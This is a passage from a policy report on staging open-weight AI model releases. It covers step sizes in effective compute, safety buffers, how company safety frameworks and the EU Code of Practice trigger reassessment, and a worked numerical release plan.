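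Doctors also treat a few people at a time and can give the next patient a lower dose, whereas a weight release reaches everyone at once. The closest medical equivalent is a 2006 trial in London, recounted in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, in which researchers gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 at the same time. All six rapidly became critically ill but survived. Ten years later, a volunteer died in a trial of another drug in France. European regulators tightened their guidelines after each case.

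Smaller steps later in the London trial couldn't have helped, because the first dose was already too high. *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, explains that the researchers calculated the dose from animal studies and got it dangerously wrong. A weak immune reaction in the monkeys should have made them more cautious. A developer's first open-weight model carries a similar risk, because the developer has no earlier stage to learn from.

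Wheeler and colleagues note that regulators may now require safety data from the first patient before doctors treat the rest of a group. Limiting access for a period before publishing the weights serves a similar purpose, though it can't show what people will do once they can alter them.

### The cost of testing more often

More releases require more tests, and testing more often may make each test worse. Anthropic gave this reason for lengthening its testing interval from three months to six in 2024. It found that the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic was testing closed models, but a shallow test is an even greater risk for a developer that publishes weights.

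The best tests tend to be the slowest. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that automated tests are fairly quick to run but often give an incomplete view of what a model can do. It takes longer to have expert testers attack the model or to run trials of how much it helps people, but these methods provide stronger evidence. If a thorough assessment takes two months and the developer can run only one at a time, testing takes a year for six releases and six months for three.

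Taking more steps also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe release, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% over three releases and 26% over six (own calculations).

Small steps can reduce some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that compare a new model with one that developers have already judged safe, and these are most useful when the two models are similar. But six models, each much like the one before, can still add up to a 64-fold rise. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic did with its fourfold trigger.

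A developer that trains several models before publishing any can also assess the strongest one thoroughly and release the weaker ones on the same evidence, as long as they are weaker in every dangerous domain. OpenAI could have done this with GPT-2, because it had trained all four sizes before most of the releases.

### Delayed benefits and defences

If every release takes three months, twofold steps deliver the strongest model nine months later than fourfold steps, and researchers and businesses have to use a weaker model in the meantime. But at the same overall pace, smaller steps benefit people sooner. A developer that doubles effective compute every three months publishes an improvement at month three, while one that quadruples it every six months publishes nothing new until month six.

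Defenders may need the stronger model too. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 partly so that people could learn to detect its output, having found that detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate and robust. It released its detector at the same time, which also helped people trying to evade detection. Publishing sample outputs before the weights, as OpenAI did in May 2019, makes the wait less of a problem for defenders.

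### Rivals and the pace of the field

Waiting achieves less if another developer publishes a comparable model in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that others had released larger language models since its August release, but it continued with its staged plan to give other developers a complete example to study. By then, staging the release probably did more to establish a practice than to keep a dangerous ability from the public.

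At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, the field takes about four months to advance twofold. A developer that took a twofold step every three months would grow 16-fold a year and outpace the field. If it had to wait 18 months between steps, as in the fraud example, it would grow only 1.6-fold a year and would be behind the field by a factor of almost six after one year (own calculations).

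A developer has some reason to take a larger step if comparable weights are already public. Its own release then adds little risk, so it can move up to that level faster than its usual rule would allow. But this applies only to dangerous abilities that the public model has, and only up to that model's level. A rival's hosted model doesn't count in the same way, because the rival can still withdraw it.

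If every developer uses its rivals to justify a larger step, nobody slows down. Anthropic says in its current policy that if one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace. It therefore makes its firmest commitments to delay depend on its rivals. It promises to delay if it clearly leads in highly capable models and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it still has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match.

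These commitments cover developing and deploying AI in general and offer little guidance on how a publisher should time its steps. But they suggest that a publisher with a clear lead should take smaller steps than one that is catching up. The leader has more time and no stronger public model to learn from, and its release adds the most risk.

### The case for almost continuous release

If small steps reduce the overshoot, a developer might publish a slightly better model every week or two. Each would be so close to the last that most of the earlier evidence should still apply, and defenders would never face a sudden jump.

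If each release has 1.1 times the effective compute of the last, a 64-fold rise takes 44 releases. To finish in 18 months, the developer would have to publish one every 12 days. If harm takes six months to appear, another 14 models would follow the one that crossed the threshold, and the latest would have nearly four times that model's effective compute (own calculations). Making the steps even smaller would barely reduce the overshoot, because it would depend almost entirely on how fast the developer raises effective compute and how long harm takes to appear.

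The models would also be hard to tell apart in tests. At the rate of gain in the earlier cyberattack illustration, a step of 1.1 times adds less than one point, while chance can move the score on a 200-task test by about six. The developer would see the trend only after publishing several releases. Very small steps are better suited to a hosted model, which the developer can replace if a later test finds a problem.

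When harm does appear promptly, the developer can estimate how small a step is worth its cost. Let c be the cost of one more release, including testing and delay, and N the number of doublings to cover. Let p be the chance that the threshold lies in that range, and k the harm from each doubling of overshoot. If x is the size of a step in doublings, the total expected cost is about

c × N / x + p × k × x / 2

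The first term is the cost of the releases, and the second is the expected harm from an average overshoot of half a step. The total is smallest when

x = √(2 × N × c / (p × k))

With six doublings and a 30% chance that the threshold lies among them, the best step is fourfold (two doublings) if each doubling of overshoot is as bad as the burden of 10 releases, and twofold (one doubling) if it is as bad as the burden of 40 (own derivation and illustration). The best number of doublings per step thus halves when the harm quadruples. The formula takes the 30% risk of crossing the threshold as given. If the harm would be catastrophic, the developer should ask whether to continue the series at all before looking for the best step.

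### Waiting periods between models

A developer can slow down by waiting longer between models instead of taking smaller steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently proposed a waiting period for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever stronger successors. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the wait. The proposal restricts how companies use their own models and sets no interval between weight releases.

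A wait may achieve little if other work continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days grossly inadequate.

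Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very low risk would require slowing down for many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

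A publisher faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a waiting period doesn't limit the size of the next step. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.4 in 60 days and 1.7 in 90 (own calculations). If the publisher keeps improving its next model while it monitors the last one, a longer wait produces more evidence but also a larger step. It therefore needs to set a maximum step as well as a minimum wait, and hold back any model that exceeds the maximum even if the wait is over.

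## Checking at each release whether the earlier evidence still applies

A maximum step only helps if the developer can tell when a new model exceeds it. Developers also publish smaller updates between planned stages, such as a version with further training or the ability to read images, and each time they have to decide whether the evidence about the earlier model still applies. Companies once promised new tests after effective compute had grown by a factor of two, four or six. Google, Meta and Anthropic now mostly look for a change that is "material", "substantial" or "significant", and decide for themselves what those words mean.

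The companies wrote these policies mostly for models on their own servers, but a publisher can use stricter versions of the same procedures to decide whether an update belongs to the current stage or starts a new one.

### Google's two-part test

Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google fully assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. A later version gets another full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

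1. It has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better than the last version that Google fully assessed. Google judges this from the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. The gain could materially undermine the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. To check this, Google may run short, automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

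A version that became much better at translation would probably meet only the first condition, so Google could skip a long assessment that would reveal little. The danger is that general benchmarks can miss some gains. For example, a version with extra training in attacking networks might score no higher on them, and Google would then have to notice the change from the model's training history.

Google still has a safety buffer but no longer gives its size. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. Google may also move a threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Moving a threshold is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but outsiders can't tell from the policy how much of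 the buffer is left.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models are more detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety procedures that a company can voluntarily follow to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

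A signatory runs light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. It chooses the trigger points and has to justify them. They can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, run-time compute or what the model can use, such as new tools. A signatory could therefore set them at a fixed multiple of compute, but the Code doesn't require this. If the light tests or incident reports raise concerns, the signatory tests more widely or does a full assessment.

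A company must always complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It has to repeat the assessment if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the original case for acceptable risk. Examples include further training, new tools, more run-time compute, a serious incident involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company itself changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It also updates its report on each of its most capable models every six months, except when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

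Under one provision, a company that argues a model's risks are acceptable must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. A publisher might write that its case fails if any fine-tuned copy solves more than 40% of a cyberattack test, or if outsiders more than double the model's effective compute (own example). This provision would be particularly useful to a publisher because its staff would later only have to check whether these conditions had been met, instead of debating whether a change was material while a release was waiting.

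The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These correspond closely to the post-release gain G, the measurement allowance E and the extrapolation error, but Samwald and colleagues give no number for any of them.

### When a model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

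A company can avoid some of the Code's duties, including outside evaluation, by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Neither the known differences between the models nor any other evidence may suggest a material increase in risk. The version of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page specifies that the benchmarks should cover both general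 capabilities and those relevant to the risk. A publisher should test both in any case.

Showing that two scores are equal takes much more testing than showing that they differ. If two equally capable models each solve about a third of 200 tasks, chance alone can make their scores differ by about 9 percentage points. Reducing that difference to 3 points would take about 1,900 tasks (own calculations), or fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. A company that runs a short test and finds no significant difference has learned little about whether the new model is stronger.

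The Code also lets companies ignore minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Once the new model has passed its own assessment, it can apparently become the reference for the next model, which may again be slightly stronger. Samwald and colleagues require a wide enough margin for uncertainty in each comparison, but they don't limit the total gain across a chain of reference models.

The timing of reports is another problem for open weights. A company must normally give the EU's AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights. The Code's remedies for an unacceptable model include withdrawing or recalling it, which the developer can't do with published weights.

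OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can slightly loosen such rules when applying them. The Code excuses a company from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not changed, whereas OpenAI requires only that they have not *materially* changed. OpenAI also says it may run light tests "from time to time". But it treats the capabilities found in a single round of testing as a lower limit, and when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. A publisher should adopt the same default.

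### Meta's reference class and Anthropic's wording

Meta makes its comparison earlier, while it is still developing the model. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, the company sets out a planned model's expected capabilities, compute, input types and form of release, then chooses comparable models, its own and other companies', as a "reference class". It tests those models too, and uses the new model's performance against expectations to decide when to test further.

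This gives Meta an early forecast, but a forecast based on a class of older models may underestimate what a new training method can do. And if Meta keeps replacing the models in the class with the latest ones, each new model may look ordinary for its class even though the whole class has become much more dangerous.

Meta publishes a new risk report when it releases a model trained from scratch. An update needs a new report if it crosses a risk threshold, or if its total compute is substantially higher than that of the last version with a report. Small updates therefore count cumulatively. If the last version with a report used 100 units of compute and each of eight later updates adds 10, the eighth counts as an 80% increase (own illustration).

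Meta's condition for capabilities is weaker. An update needs a report if it materially increases the capabilities of an existing released model in a risky domain, for example through new tools. That model could itself be a recent update. Modifications Meta considers non-material inherit the earlier model's risk rating, even if they increase its capabilities in such a domain. Several cheap improvements to the model's reasoning could therefore add up without meeting either condition.

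Meta also updates its report when it moves a model from closed to open release. A clean record on the company's servers is partly due to controls that disappear once the weights are public, so the earlier evidence may no longer apply even if the model is unchanged.

Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, from July 2026) leaves the most to judgement, with the phrase "significantly more capable" and no fixed multiple.

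### How small changes add up

Each of these tests can fail if the developer compares a new version only with the one before it. Suppose a developer treats a doubling of effective compute as material and publishes six updates that each multiply it by 1.5. The table shows the result under each method of comparison (own calculations).

| Update | Effective compute | Rise since the previous update | Rise since the last fully assessed model |
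| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, fully assessed | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times: full assessment |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times: full assessment |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 11.4 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times: full assessment |

A developer that compares each update only with the previous one never finds a material change. By the fifth update, its model has more than seven times the effective compute of the only one it has fully assessed, which exceeds a sixfold buffer. If it instead compares each update with the last fully assessed model, as Google does, every model it publishes has less than twice the effective compute of one it has fully assessed.

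Gains are also easier to detect between models that are further apart. Suppose each update adds 3 points to the score on a 200-task cyberattack test, starting from 32%. Comparing the first two models would show a significant gain only about 9% of the time. After four updates, the total gain would be 12 points, and comparing the latest model with the original would show a significant gain about 70% of the time (own calculations).

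The developer should keep a separate reference model for each risk. The Code lets developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a developer might repeat its cyber tests for a new version and carry over the biology results. The reference for biology is then still the older model. If the developer updates both references to the new version, small gains in biology can accumulate unnoticed. The developer shouldn't update a reference after light tests either, since they show only that a full assessment didn't seem necessary.

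The public record needs its own reference point, because it lags further behind the newest model when harm takes time to appear. If harm takes six months to appear and each release, three months apart, doubles capability, the developer would be extrapolating from that record across a fourfold increase in capability (own calculation).

### Releasing a model because similar ones are already public

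A developer can also compare its model with other companies' open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The company added that defenders already had to cope with models at least as strong. Google similarly accepts that releasing a model externally probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards.

The argument is sound when the new model is no more useful to an attacker than what is already available. Keeping it private would then deny researchers and businesses its benefits while doing little to hinder attackers. However, Thinking Machines itself says that not advancing the most dangerous capabilities is important but not sufficient, and it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

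Marginal risk can be low even when both models are unsafe. If somebody has already published a model above the threshold of concern, a second one might add little risk, but the total would still be unacceptable. The comparison also doesn't measure the distance to the threshold, so a developer that relied on it alone wouldn't know how large its safety buffer was when planning the next stage.

Small steps can add up across companies too. Suppose each developer calls its model comparable if it has no more than 1.3 times the effective compute of the strongest open-weight model. Seven releases at that limit, each by a different company, would raise the effective compute of the strongest open-weight model by a factor of 6.3, enough to use up a sixfold buffer (own calculation). Every company could truthfully say that it added little to what was already public. Each release also makes the next one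 easier to justify, and a marginal-risk estimate that considers only the developer's own model misses this effect.

A developer can prevent this in its own releases by refusing any upward margin in any dangerous domain, after allowing for measurement error. It should also compare its model with a single rival, because a model that matches one company's best cyber model and another's best biology model could be more dangerous than either by combining their abilities. The Code takes this stricter approach when it exempts a model from security measures only if its capabilities are *inferior* to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

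The developer also needs a baseline that doesn't rise with each release. OpenAI defines one of its tiers of biological and chemical risk by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta defines the catastrophes it considers by what people couldn't achieve with existing tools without general-purpose AI. A comparison with such a baseline includes the total of seven small gains, whichever companies made them. OpenAI and Meta use these baselines to classify risks, but a developer could use one to check how much its release and all earlier ones have added in total.

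### Fixed multiples compared with judgement

A fixed multiple is easier to plan around than a word like "material", because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. Two careful people can disagree about whether the same evidence meets a standard like "material". They might disagree about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, which did better than Opus 4.5 on general and virology tests but not in the laboratory planning trials.

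Companies can game either approach. A company facing a twofold limit might stop at 1.9 times, or choose an estimate of effective compute that keeps it below 2. A judgement-based test may leave the decision about what is material to people who want to release the model. The Code reduces this risk by requiring companies to explain their reasoning to a regulator, though for open weights the explanation may come too late.

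Judging whether earlier evidence still applies, instead of fully assessing every release, can save a lot of work. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. A developer that published an update every month and fully assessed each one would spend about 240 working days a year on testing, nearly the whole working year. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.2, and a full assessment were required only when effective compute had doubled since the last one, every fourth update would need one, which would take about 60 days a year (own calculations).

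Judgement also copes better with surprises that people notice. A rule based on training compute might miss a new tool or a way of teaching a model to reason that takes little compute, while a tester who sees the model do something unexpected can ask for more time. Fixed numbers can go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass that level within a few years, and suggested exploring thresholds that consider capability. A threshold set as a multiple of the last assessed model's training compute stays relevant longer than an absolute number because it changes with each model assessed.

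But testers who rely on judgement will probably miss a new ability that the light tests don't cover, because they have no reason to look further. A fixed limit on compute or time requires a full assessment anyway.

### A rule that combines the two

A publisher can get most of the benefits of both by letting judgement bring an assessment forward but never cancel one that a fixed limit requires. The following procedure is this report's own proposal:

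1. For each serious risk, identify the last model that had a full assessment of that risk. Measure the new model's step from it on the scales chosen in advance, and use the largest result.
2. Start a new stage if that step reaches a fixed limit, or if six months have passed since the full assessment. Nobody in the company can waive this.
3. Start a new stage earlier if the model has a new type of input, tool or training method that could matter for the risk, if one of the written conditions for withdrawing the safety case has come true, or if any tester has a specific reason to doubt the old evidence.
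4. If none of this applies, publish the update on the existing evidence, but keep the same reference model.
5. Before publishing a new stage, complete the full assessment and check the step against the buffer rule, the back-test and the public record. Only a full assessment moves the reference forward.

The fixed limit can't be larger than the step the buffer rule allows. For an update without a full assessment, it should be smaller, because the developer would rely on light tests. If the buffer rule allows a twofold step, the developer might set the limit at 1.4 times the effective compute of the reference model, which is half a doubling. It could then publish one update at 1.2 times, but a second 1.2-fold update would bring the total to 1.44 and require a full assessment (own illustration).

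A short test can't reliably distinguish a step of 1.2 from one of 1.4. The developer should therefore use such a test to raise its compute-based estimate of the step, but not to lower it. This rule will cause some unnecessary assessments, especially for updates that use a lot of compute to improve harmless skills. If those assessments become too expensive, the developer can publish fewer updates, or offer them only on its own servers until the next stage is due.

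## A worked release plan with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to publish a series of open-weight models, the last with 64 times the effective compute of the first. The plan below tracks one danger, help with cyberattacks. A real developer would repeat the calculation for each danger and use the smallest resulting step. The developer and its numbers are invented, and all calculations in this section are our own.

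| Input | Assumed value | Evidence that would supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range from first model to last | 64 times | Training records, checked against a capability index and cyberattack tests |
| Safety buffer, B | 12 | The alert score and an estimated score for a model at the threshold of concern, converted to effective compute |
| Measurement allowance, E | 1.5 | Retests of the developer's older models with better prompts and tools |
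| Post-release gain, G | 2.5 | Tests of the best outside versions of earlier open-weight models |
| Observation time per stage | 3 months | How long outsiders took to improve earlier models, and how long misuse took to surface |

B is the hardest of these to support. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leaders, suggests publishing two sets of test scores, and B is the distance between them. The first set consists of scores below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the dangerous level. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a model at that level would score. The template gives no figures for either set, and the second remains a guess until somebody tests a model at the dangerous level.

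To set G, the developer has to decide whose improvements to count. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. It points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The developer should therefore base G on the best version that anyone is likely to publish, even if it mainly worries about amateurs.

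### The original schedule

The buffer rule limits S to 12 / (1.5 × 2.5), or 3.2. Three steps of that size would cover only a 33-fold range, so the developer needs four. It uses equal steps of about 2.8 times each, a little below the limit.

| Release | Month | Effective compute | Upper limit after test error and outside improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
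| 3 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 22.6 | 85 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 240 |

The alert threshold is a test score, and the developer doesn't know how much effective compute a model will need to reach it, so the series may end before the fifth release. If the developer could show that its first model was far below the threshold, the same reasoning would allow a larger first step, but this is hard to show when early models score close to zero.

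No stage comes before the first release, so the decision to release depends entirely on direct tests. If the model tests below the alert level, test error and outside improvement could together make its capability 3.75 times the measured level, well within the buffer of 12.

The developer watches each release for about two months and assesses the next model in the third month. This schedule is feasible if the next model is ready on time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of whether a model removes the main obstacles to an attack take from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold, or longer if the first results raise questions.

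Three months is long enough to see early outside improvements but too short to learn much about misuse, since even after 100 failed attacks the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The wait is mainly for measuring G and catching early signs of misuse, so protection against a catastrophe has to come from the tests and the buffer.

### What the developer checks before each release

The developer writes these rules before the first release. They are a proposal, and no company is known to use them.

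| Check | Go on | Take a smaller step | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of the next model, fine-tuned for attacks and without safeguards | Score and its upper error limit are below the alert | Score is below the alert but its upper limit is not | Score is at or above the alert |
| Forecast from earlier models, written down before the test | Score is below the upper prediction limit | Score is above the limit | Scores of two successive models are above their limits |
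| Size of the step, on the scale that shows the largest gain | At most S | More than S | No test can measure it |
| Best outside versions of the published models | G is no higher than assumed | G is higher, but the new S is above 1 | The new S is 1 or less |
| Public record since the last release | No serious misuse or preparation for it | Shared attack tools, or copies fine-tuned for attacks | A serious incident traced to one of the models |

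When the checks give different results, the developer follows the most cautious one. For example, a good public record can't make up for a test score above the alert. "Smaller step" means holding back the planned model and preparing one with about half as many doublings of effective compute, so a 2.8-fold step becomes about 1.7-fold. The new model must pass the same checks, and if G has risen, the step must also satisfy the new S. "Stop" means releasing no more weights until the developer has found the cause and the outside reviewer accepts the explanation.

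The people who run the tests shouldn't make the release decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that separate the two jobs so that testers are less exposed to pressure from the project. These companies also give named decision-makers the authority to refuse a release. The Forum also describes testers setting their methods and scoring rules in advance, but warns that this is sometimes undesirable because problems with a test often appear only when somebody runs it. The developer can allow corrections if it reports the result under both the old and new rules.

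DeepSeek's policy provides a recent example of a release committee. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release the weights of any model that matches or exceeds the strongest existing open-weight model in one of the policy's risk areas. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. This gives it a lot of knowledge, but some members work for teams that probably want the release to go ahead.

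METR's template adds an outside check. Before training a stronger model, the developer writes down how much further it can safely scale, using test results, scaling laws and records of what the model did. A committee and an outside organisation review the case. The invented developer applies the same arrangement to publication, so its committee and an outside reviewer must both approve each release. Either can require a smaller step or a stop, but even together they can't approve a step larger than S.

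The reviewer needs access to the weights because, as AISI points out, an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks from modifying a model.

### A larger outside gain than expected

The first two releases go as planned. In month 5, a software company publishes a version of the second model that it has retrained for programming, and this version does much better on the developer's cyberattack test than the original.

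Outside companies sometimes invest this heavily in somebody else's weights. Cursor built Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from that base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's share was even larger for Composer 2.5, so outsiders may keep investing in the same weights long after their release.

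The developer could easily miss such a gain or misjudge its size. Suppose the second model scored 20%, and scores rise at the same rate as in the earlier cyberattack illustration. An outside version with a G of 2.5 would then score about 26%, and one with a G of 4 about 29%. On a 200-task test, a measured score of 29% would be compatible with a G from about 1.6 to almost 9, even if the original 20% were exact. With 2,000 tasks, the range would be about 3 to 5.

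The developer therefore lengthens its test, and its cautious estimate of G is now 4. The largest allowable step falls to 12 / (1.5 × 4), or 2. From the second model, at 2.8, the developer still has to cover a 22.6-fold range. Four twofold steps would cover only a 16-fold range, so it needs five steps of about 1.9 times each, instead of the three left in the original plan.

| Month | Effective compute, original plan | Effective compute, revised plan |
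| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 22.6 | 9.8 |
| 12 | 64 | 18.4 |
| 15 | – | 34.3 |
| 18 | – | 64 |

The last release moves from month 12 to month 18. If the developer has already trained the 8-unit model for month 6, it can hold that model back and release it later. Steps of 1.7, 1.7, 2, 2 and 2 also reach 64 in five releases, with the 8-unit model going out in month 9. The developer still has to produce a weaker model for month 6, and if it has no suitable one, the schedule may slip further.

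If the developer had known from the start that G was 4, it would have planned six twofold steps, and the last release would still have come in month 18. Finding out late caused no delay, but the developer has already taken a 2.8-fold step when the limit should have been 2.

### Rechecking the weights already public

The developer now has to reassess the two models it can't withdraw. Both tested below the alert level, but with an E of 1.5 and a G of 4, their real capability after outside improvement could be up to 6 times that level. The threshold of concern is 12 times the alert level, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of 2 if the developer's tests were right to within E.

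The second model has less protection against a bad test than the developer intended. The step, the measurement allowance and the new G multiply to 17, which is more than the buffer. If the second model's test missed everything new about it, the model could be above the threshold of concern after outsiders improve it. The developer can rule this out if the first model tested at least 29% below the alert level in effective compute, because 17 times 0.71 is about 12, the size of the buffer. Otherwise, the developer is relying on the second model's own test and should repeat it with the methods the outside company used.

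The public models would become a serious concern if G reached 8. E × G would then be 12, and a model that had tested just below the alert could be at the threshold. The developer should therefore keep testing new outside versions, even after it has moved on to later stages.

If a published model turns out to be above the threshold, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. The developer could warn defenders, share what it knows about likely attacks and ask hosting sites to act on the most dangerous versions. This may give defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

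Other companies will keep improving their models during the six-month delay. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, an estimate Hedlin cites, then by month 18 they may be able to do what only closed models could do in month 12. The developer's last model would then add less marginal risk, but the threshold of concern would stay the same, and Wallace and colleagues warn that overall risk can still build up over a series of releases. A competitor's release is therefore not a reason to drop the buffer rule.

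### Which input matters most

The next table returns to the original plan and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Largest step | Steps needed | Last release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2 | 4 | month 12 |
| B is 24 | 6.4 | 3 | month 9 |
| B is 6 | 1.6 | 9 | month 27 |
| E is 1.2 | 4 | 3 | month 9 |
| E is 3 | 1.6 | 9 | month 27 |
| G is 2 | 4 | 3 | month 9 |
| G is 4 | 2 | 6 | month 18 |
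| G is 5 | 1.6 | 9 | month 27 |
| G is 10 | 0.8 | none allowed | – |
| Range is 256 times | 3.2 | 5 | month 15 |
| Observation takes 9 months | 3.2 | 4 | month 36 |

Only B / (E × G) matters, so halving B has the same effect as doubling E or G, and the most important input is the one the developer is most likely to have badly wrong. In this table that is G, because another invention as useful as reasoning could raise it to 10 and end the series. B could also end the series if it turned out to be 3.75 or less, and the developer has even less evidence about B than about G.

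Overestimating B is worse than underestimating it. If B is twice as large as assumed, the developer could have finished three months earlier. If B is half as large as assumed, the safe schedule takes 15 months longer, and a developer that keeps to the original schedule takes steps twice as large as it should.

The range makes little difference, because a series that ends four times higher needs only one more step. A longer observation time delays the last release but doesn't change the largest step. The delay may still be worthwhile if the developer learns that G is higher than they thought.

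### When no step is allowed

Several errors that might each look modest can together make the plan fail. If B is 8 instead of 12, E is 2 instead of 1.5 and G is 4 instead of 2.5, the largest step is 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, so the developer has no evidence that supports publishing a stronger model.

More testing may allow a larger step. If retests with better tools bring E down to 1.2, the largest step rises to about 1.7. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune its models as outsiders would and test the improved versions instead. If outsiders could then add only a G of 2, the largest step rises to 2. But better testing usually raises a model's score as well, and if the score reaches the alert, the developer has to stop, whatever the formula allows. It should also repeat old tests, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that outside techniques often improve quickly after a release and suggests treating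 results as valid for a limited time.

The developer can also offer the stronger model on its own servers. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access to other users, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines includes in its staged path, could also give the developer an early estimate of G, because it could test the best versions its customers make before anyone has the weights. The estimate would probably be low, since people with harmful plans have good reason to avoid a monitored service.

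If neither option produces enough evidence, the developer publishes no further weights in the series. That decision need not be permanent, because the threshold depends partly on society's ability to withstand harm, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If defenders repaired enough software to raise the threshold of concern by half, B would go from 8 to 12 and the largest step from 1 to 1.5. The developer would need evidence of those repairs, because time alone doesn't raise the threshold. The threshold could also fall if attackers adapt faster than defenders.

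### Signs that the plan is failing

- **Forecasts miss in the same direction.** If several models in a row score higher than the central forecast, the developer is probably underestimating its next model too. Unbiased forecasts would be too low three times in a row about one time in eight, so this isn't proof. But a series of five releases is too short to wait for proof.
- **The alert threshold rises after a model reaches it.** Fast progress can be a good reason to lower an alert, but raising it to let a finished model through is much harder to defend. METR's template calls for a public record of such changes, with reasons.
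- **One input improves just when another gets worse.** After the surprise in month 5, raising B from 12 to about 19 would restore the original 3.2-fold step. The developer should accept such a change only if the outside reviewer would have accepted the same evidence before the surprise.
- **G is still rising when the next release is due.** The latest measurement is then probably too low for the next three months, let alone for the life of the weights.
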